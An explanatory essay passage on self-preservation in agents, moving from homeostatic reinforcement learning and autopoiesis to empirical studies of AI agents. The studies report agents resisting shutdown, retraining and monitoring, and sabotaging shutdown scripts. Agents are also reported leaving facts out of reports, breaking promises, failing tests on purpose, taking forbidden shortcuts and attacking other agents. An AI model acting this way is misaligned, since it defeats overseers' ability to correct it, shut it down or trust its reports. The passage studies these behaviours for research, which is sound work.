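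These cases test what an agent is trying to preserve, which isn't quite the same as whether it is like an organism. Decision theory can also describe an agent whose final goal is survival, such as Ring and Orseau's survival agent. An agent that wanted its present body to last would refuse the successor and leave the battery to burn, even if it did none of its own repairs.

### Bodily needs as rewards

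Homeostatic reinforcement learning connects the two accounts by rewarding an agent for keeping its body in good condition. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) traces the idea to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals choose actions to reduce their drives. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave it a mathematical form. They describe the body's condition by variables $h_1,\dots,h_N$, such as temperature and glucose level, each with an ideal value or set point $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance from the set points,

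$$D_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m},$$

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ control how quickly the drive grows with distance. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the only variable is the parcel robot's battery charge, with a set point of 80 per cent. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, the drive is the square of the distance from 80:

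| Change in charge | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 per cent | 2,500 | 900 | 1,600 |
| 60 to 80 per cent | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 80 to 100 per cent | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The same amount of charge is more rewarding to a robot whose battery is nearly empty, just as food is more rewarding to a hungry animal. Past the set point, additional charge is a punishment. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives the same effect for an agent that keeps consuming after meeting a need. Like the robot with the shelf, such an agent has no reason to collect as much as it can.

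Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising these rewards and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided that the agent discounts the future. If each later step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ less than 1, collecting the terms in the sum of rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t.$$

The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it gets the most reward by making its later drives as small as possible. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way cancel, and the total reward depends only on the starting and final drives. The robot could then let its battery fall to 1 per cent and recharge it later without reducing its total reward, even if one more delay would have stranded it.

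The theory also covers learning to prevent a problem. In an earlier experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of ethanol after the same cue each time. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had started to compensate for a drop that never came. A simulated agent that received reward for reducing its drive learned the same response. Keramati and Gutkin expect animals to learn deliberate actions this way too, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold.

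A decision theorist can accept all of this and still say that stability is just one more goal. The proof works for any set points, including fatal ones. If an engineer sets the ideal charge at zero, the robot earns reward by draining its battery. Yoshida and Man insist that set points are "not arbitrarily defined" but fundamental to whether the agent can function. That is true of animals, because ancestors with badly wrong set points would have left no descendants. In a simulation, though, a researcher chooses the set points, and the equations allow choices that would kill the agent.

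A defender of the biological account can also object that the reward doesn't necessarily favour staying active. Suppose the robot's battery is at 80 per cent. A shift would take it down to 60, for a reward of −400, and recharging would then bring back 400. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the recharge is worth only 360 at the start of the shift, so working and then recharging has a total value of −40. If someone switches the robot off instead and the battery holds its charge, the drive stays at zero and the total is 0, so the robot gets a higher value from being switched off than from working.

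As soon as an animal stops looking after itself, it starts to cool, dry out and run short of glucose, which moves it away from its set points and raises its drive. Homeostatic reward therefore keeps an agent active when its body is precarious, but may lead it to switch off when its body isn't. Yoshida and Man build in part of this precariousness through what they call vulnerability, meaning that an agent in poor condition also becomes worse at regulating its condition. An engineer could instead add "hours worked" to the robot's list of needs. The robot would then leave the cupboard, but the need would come from the engineer, so a biologist would say that the robot's purpose was still external.

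### Organisms that don't preserve themselves

The most serious objection to the biological account is that some living things act in ways that kill them. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and cells in a healthy body destroy themselves when the body is better off without them. If an organism's reason to act comes from its own continued existence, these behaviours look like failures, although they are normal for the species.

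A defender can reply that what is maintained is a larger unit, such as the body that outlives its cells or the colony that outlives the bee. This works fairly well for cells, since the body they die for also produces and maintains them. It works less well for salmon, because a line of descent has no membrane and doesn't rebuild itself as a single unit, so the dying parent isn't part of a larger organism. Natural selection is a better explanation, since it can favour a behaviour that kills the animal if that behaviour produces enough descendants. Salmon that put everything into one spawning left more offspring, which inherited the tendency.

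Because the definition of autopoiesis leaves out reproduction, it can't predict when an organism will protect itself and when it will sacrifice itself for its young. Animals like Pacific salmon, which die after spawning, also weaken the claim that every living thing has a fundamental drive to persist.

Barrett raises a related problem about organisms that do survive. If continued existence is the only basic value, it counts against states that threaten the organism but doesn't rank the safe ones. A well-fed animal at play would be doing no better than one lying still. Barrett doubts that such a value can explain growth, creativity or enjoyment. Barrett also thinks that adding adaptivity doesn't solve the problem, because an adaptive system still aims only to restore itself and would improve only by luck.

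### Who is the agent that persists?

Decision theory has the opposite weakness. It can explain why an agent with a goal would want to exist next year, but it assumes that the agent already exists and that one could recognise it next year. Garrabrant and colleagues openly take as their framework's "most fundamental building block" that an agent can freely choose among available actions. The table $C_1$ lists what robot A could do, but one could draw a similar table for a storm that might turn north or south. The table doesn't explain what makes the robot a chooser, or what holds it together while it chooses.

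Bostrom thinks a group of software agents that can exchange memories, download skills and change bodies might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate individuals. It would then be hard to say which of them had survived. We could track a goal instead, but that wouldn't identify a particular robot, because two rival robots can have the same goal, and a robot that has changed its goal still occupies the same charging station.

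The assumption also causes trouble inside the calculations. Suppose the parcel robot includes itself in its model of the world and becomes certain that it will have its gears serviced. To check that this is the better choice, it tries to work out how likely each outcome is if it skips the service. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the usual formula for a conditional probability then breaks down. For any outcome $B$,

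$$P(B \mid \text{skip}) = \frac{P(B \text{ and skip})}{P(\text{skip})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

A dualistic agent such as AIXI avoids this because it never has to predict its own actions, but an embedded agent that knows itself well enough loses that protection.

A decision theorist can reply that a theory of choice doesn't have to explain where agents come from. That is reasonable as long as nothing in the decision problem can destroy the agent. Garrabrant's later work tries to assume less. *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an AXRP interview, presents it as an attempt to model how one event depends on another without starting from notions such as belief or agency. Even if it succeeds, a description of which events depend on which wouldn't by itself identify a system that repairs its own parts. That would still require examining what the parts do to each other, as a biologist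 does with a cell.

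## Do present AI agents protect themselves, and for what reason?

Researchers can now test working AI agents on choices like the parcel robot's decision about its successor. Most of these agents are language models that act through software tools, for example by sending messages or editing records. Zhang and colleagues built 142 test scenarios, called SURVAIVAL, in which a human gives an agent a decision that affects the agent itself.

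In one scenario, an agent that checks doses for a hospital pharmacy has to report a safety incident involving its own checks, and it will lose its position as a result. The human leaves the decision to the agent and then stays silent, so the outcome depends on the agent alone. Other scenarios ask an agent to accept shutdown, monitoring or retraining, to hand its work to a replacement, or to give up access to a system. The hospitals and companies are fictional, and another language model plays the human and writes the result of every tool the agent uses.

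Zhang and colleagues use "self-preservation" for any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the agent's reason. They don't count checking the facts first, refusing to take part or working badly throughout.

Zhang and colleagues score behaviour and outcome separately. A language model acting as judge reads the conversation and the record of the agent's tool use, then rates the agent from 0, if it promptly carries out the step the human needs, to 3, if it refuses or thwarts that step. Even a 1, given to an agent that protests and then complies, counts as self-preservation. Fixed rules then check the record to see whether the step happened. Two judge models from different developers agreed on whether an agent had shown self-preservation in 96.1 per cent of episodes. The main judge's agreement with human raters, on episodes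 not used to tune it, was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How often agents protect themselves

Fifteen models from six developers produced 6,944 episodes, and 26.4 per cent of these contained self-preservation. In 70 per cent of those cases, the human didn't get the outcome they needed. Self-preservation rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from Google. Anthropic's models also differed widely. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest.

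These rates combine quite different behaviours. In 43 per cent of its self-preservation cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable, and many employers would prefer it. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55 per cent of its cases, for example by leaving facts out of a report, and intervened directly to keep itself running in 46 per cent.

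Across all the self-preservation cases, agents' statements matched their actions only 43 per cent of the time. In another 35 per cent of cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did. Some of these broken promises may reflect a lack of ability, since weaker agents sometimes end a conversation too early.

The overall rate also isn't an estimate for everyday use. Zhang and colleagues identified eight pressures that might encourage self-preservation, such as permanent deletion or the lack of later review, and wrote the 46 basic scenarios with all eight at a high level. Each of the other 96 scenarios reduces only one pressure.

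### What the agents were protecting

In the self-preservation cases, agents cited their own fate 37 per cent of the time, the task 30 per cent and other people 19 per cent. These stated reasons may not be the real ones. Zhang and colleagues could also examine the reasoning text that one model, gpt-oss-120b, produced before replying. That text was mainly about the model's own survival in 35 of its 79 self-preservation cases, but its reply to the human gave this reason in only 17 of the 35.

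Changing the scenario and seeing which behaviour changes gives better evidence. In twelve of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues softened the threat so that the agent kept its settings and stored data and faced limits on what it could do instead of deletion. The share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. Agents cited their own fate in 3 per cent of all episodes, down from 10 per cent, and still cited the task in 12 per cent.

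When the scenario instead guaranteed that the work would get done without the agent, the number of episodes citing the task fell by about half, while the number citing the agent's own fate stayed the same. Each kind of reason became less common when the scenario removed the concern behind it, which would be hard to explain if the stated reasons were meaningless. But the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable, because removing the threat of deletion meant rewriting several sentences and guaranteeing the work meant rewriting one.

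Zhang and colleagues also wrote matched pairs of scenarios, in which the agent makes the same decision but the cost falls on someone or something else:

| Decision | One version | Rate | Other version | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | It will monitor the agent | 21% | It will monitor another agent or a human | 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | 24% | The score changes nothing | 5% |
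| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes | 54% | The memory holds no such notes | 10% |
| Choose which services survive a cost cut | An ordinary tool should go | 64% | The agent should go | 51% |

The first two pairs suggest that agents sometimes resist a change because it affects them. But an agent might fail the knowledge test on purpose to keep doing its job, so a higher rate doesn't show that the agent values survival for its own sake.

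In the clinic example, deleting the agent's memory would destroy notes that a free clinic has nowhere else. The agent needed only to tell the human about them, so keeping or copying the memory counted as self-preservation. But the agent's fate is the same in both versions, so only the clinic's loss can account for the rise from 10 to 54 per cent. In the cost-cut example, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves (the difference could be chance), and none cited their own fate. So some of the 26.4 per cent is resistance on behalf of someone or something else.

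### Unfinished work and doubtful orders

Earlier experiments suggested that models resisted shutdown mainly because their work was unfinished. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models simple maths problems and set up a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Some models interfered with the shutdown. According to Zhang and colleagues, stronger instructions to allow the shutdown reduced sabotage in most models but didn't eliminate it. Telling models that they would never run again modestly increased sabotage in those that already showed it.

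*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis that attributes much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown has to guess which instruction matters more. If clearer wording changes its behaviour a lot and the prospect of never running again changes it only a little, the model is probably trying to complete its task, though it may also have a weaker preference for staying on.

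Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a similar test with a robot dog. The language model controlling the dog had the task of patrolling a room, and could see through the dog's camera when a person pressed a red shutdown button. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ten trials are too few to determine whether a real body makes a difference.

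Resistance was much rarer when researchers interrupted ordinary programming work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions and gave the agent a way to check that each request came from its operator. In 63,000 tests across seven models, agents failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on sessions recorded with real developers.

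When the agents didn't comply with a shutdown request, many of them put the task first or wrote that they had nearly finished. One model confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a completed repair. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious.

An agent that ignores an unverified order may be protecting its operator's work from an impostor. When Claude Fable 5 could not check requests, it failed to comply with 23 per cent of genuine ones on the command-line tasks, up from zero. But when Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files the agents had to read, Fable 5 stopped for only 1 of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

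Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate of self-preservation in SURVAIVAL, failed to comply with at most 1.1 per cent of the verifiable requests in each of Biyani and colleagues' three settings. Those requests were direct orders that didn't threaten the model with deletion. In SURVAIVAL, the agent discovers what a step will do to it and then has to decide whether to take it. Either difference might explain the gap. Biyani and colleagues note that their tests would miss an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request. They also note that the tests cover only goals given in the prompt, so an agent with goals from training might behave differently.

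### Disagreement about threats of deletion

SURVAIVAL found that the threat of deletion matters a great deal, but other studies from 2026 disagree about this. Mia Hopman and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues summarise, studied scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal its users don't share. Removing a threat of deletion almost eliminated scheming for one model and one prompt.

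Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no such effect. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 per cent. When a task was already critical, adding a threat to the agent's existence lowered the rate by 0.5 percentage points, or one trial in 210. When the official procedure could no longer complete the task, shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 trials.

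Even when the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. This supports the idea that they were pursuing a goal, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a motive.

The studies may not contradict each other. Most of the seven shortcuts, such as moving credits from another team's budget, help the agent finish a task but don't obviously keep it running, so an agent that wanted to survive would have little reason to take them more often under threat. In SURVIVAL, by contrast, the agent saves itself by blocking the human's decision.

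The choice of models may also matter. Removing the threat of deletion reduced outcome-blocking self-preservation by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but barely changed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other Gemini model produced two-thirds of the shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded, so the average effect they measured could be near zero even if the threat strongly affects some other models.

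### Agents without a task

If agents protected themselves only because they had unfinished work, an agent with no work to finish wouldn't protect itself. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested this with an earlier generation of models. Its simulation is based on Sugarscape, a computer model from the 1990s in which agents compete for resources on a grid. Each agent loses energy at every step and "dies" when it runs out. It can share energy with other agents or kill them and take their energy. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal.

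In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. The two Claude models never attacked, and one of them shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. The researchers then added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and one Gemini model's fell to zero, while the other's stayed at 50 per cent. All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that there were six trials per condition and that GPT-4o would have gone from five attacks to one.

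GPT-4o's aggression weakened when the danger was described as a game. Masumori and Ikegami think this may be a sign that the aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. But the agent was in a simulation both times, and its hardware was never at risk. Only the description changed, so the result fits better with a model that continues whatever kind of story its prompt begins. Their broader explanation is that models learn to reason about survival from human writing, which is full of such reasoning. They didn't test this by changing the training text.

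A second experiment told the agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. When the path was safe, nearly all the models always complied. When it crossed poison, compliance fell from 100 to 33.3 per cent for three of them, while three others still complied every time. The drop is only weak evidence that survival took priority over the task. The prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon", so an agent could have expected to die before it reached the treasure, and therefore to fail the task anyway.

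Other experiments have separated the role a model plays from the model itself. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees the same performance figures twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. A third version has the model judge as a neutral party. Zhang and colleagues report from this work that models favour themselves most when the successor is only slightly better. The same model plays both parts, so the "self" it favours is a role the prompt assigns.

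Some models also protect one another. University of California researchers who studied this behaviour suggested that models may be copying the human tendency to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Neither explanation involves an agent's concern for its own hardware.

### Hardware, goals or human habits?

These experiments leave three possible explanations. An agent might model its own substrate and protect it, it might resist shutdown because it is following a goal, or it might be repeating human patterns from its training text. More than one can be true. An agent could learn from novels to treat shutdown as death and also work out which computer it must keep running to finish its job.

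The evidence that agents model their substrate is the weakest. In SURVAIVAL, the agent learns from text what will happen to it, and it has no server to inspect. Language models also have little information about the hardware that runs them. In the robot experiment, the model had to connect a button it could see with the dog's shutdown, but switching off a robot dog doesn't erase the language model that controls it. Resisting shutdown therefore doesn't show that an agent has a model of its processors.

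SURVIVAL also counts against the last claim in the argument from competence to self-protection, that an agent which models its own hardware will protect itself. All fifteen models received the same information about what would happen to them, yet their rates ranged from 4 to 64 per cent. Knowing the consequences of a shutdown isn't enough to make an agent resist it. A defender of the claim could answer that reading about a deletion is different from having a working model of one's hardware, and no experiment here tests an agent that clearly has such a model.

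The evidence for goal-following is stronger. Agents broke more rules when a task couldn't succeed otherwise, and they resisted less for the task's sake when someone else would do the work. This fits the incentive that the power-seeking theorem and the off-switch game describe, although an agent can also behave this way out of a habit of finishing tasks, without calculating anything.

Goals from the prompt don't fully explain self-preservation. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, they cited their own fate in fewer cases and the task in just as many. The agents might value their own continuation, or they might be writing what a person in their position would write. In their reasoning text, two models described nearly every episode as a test, but they still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent of the episodes with saved reasoning. For the model with the higher rate,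 Zhang and colleagues think this may reflect how it interprets its assigned role. An agent playing a role can still do damage if its tools are real.

An experiment to separate the explanations would have to vary the hardware, the task and the wording independently. Suppose the parcel robot's main model can run on either of two identical computers, and the engineers notify the agent that computer B will shut down at noon. In half the trials the model is running on B. They don't tell the agent which computer the model is using, but it can find out by checking which one gets busier when it does more work. The engineers also vary whether another agent will sort the remaining parcels, and whether they describe the shutdown in neutral words or as a death.

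| Change | If the agent protects its own substrate | If it follows its goal | If it repeats human patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is running on B | More resistance | More, unless another agent will finish the work | No change |
| Another agent will finish the work | No change | Less resistance | Little change |
| The notice uses the language of death | No change | No change | More resistance |

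The most informative trials would use a neutral notice and have another agent ready to finish the work. If the agent protected computer B only when running on it, the agent would have to know which hardware it depended on and have a reason to protect that hardware beyond finishing the parcels. That reason could still have come from human writing. To test this, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories about people and machines that fear death, and run the same trials on both. They would also have to check that removing those stories hadn't made the model worse at planning in general, since a poor planner might fail to protect anything.

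Even a clear result would not show what happens inside the agent. In 2025, Palisade Research wrote that behavioural research on AI mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in a certain way but tell us less about when or why it does. Palisade plans to vary prompts and environments systematically and to examine the internal activity of models with public weights. In the experiment with two computers, researchers could look for an internal signal that represents which computer the agent is using, suppress it, and see whether the agent still protects B.
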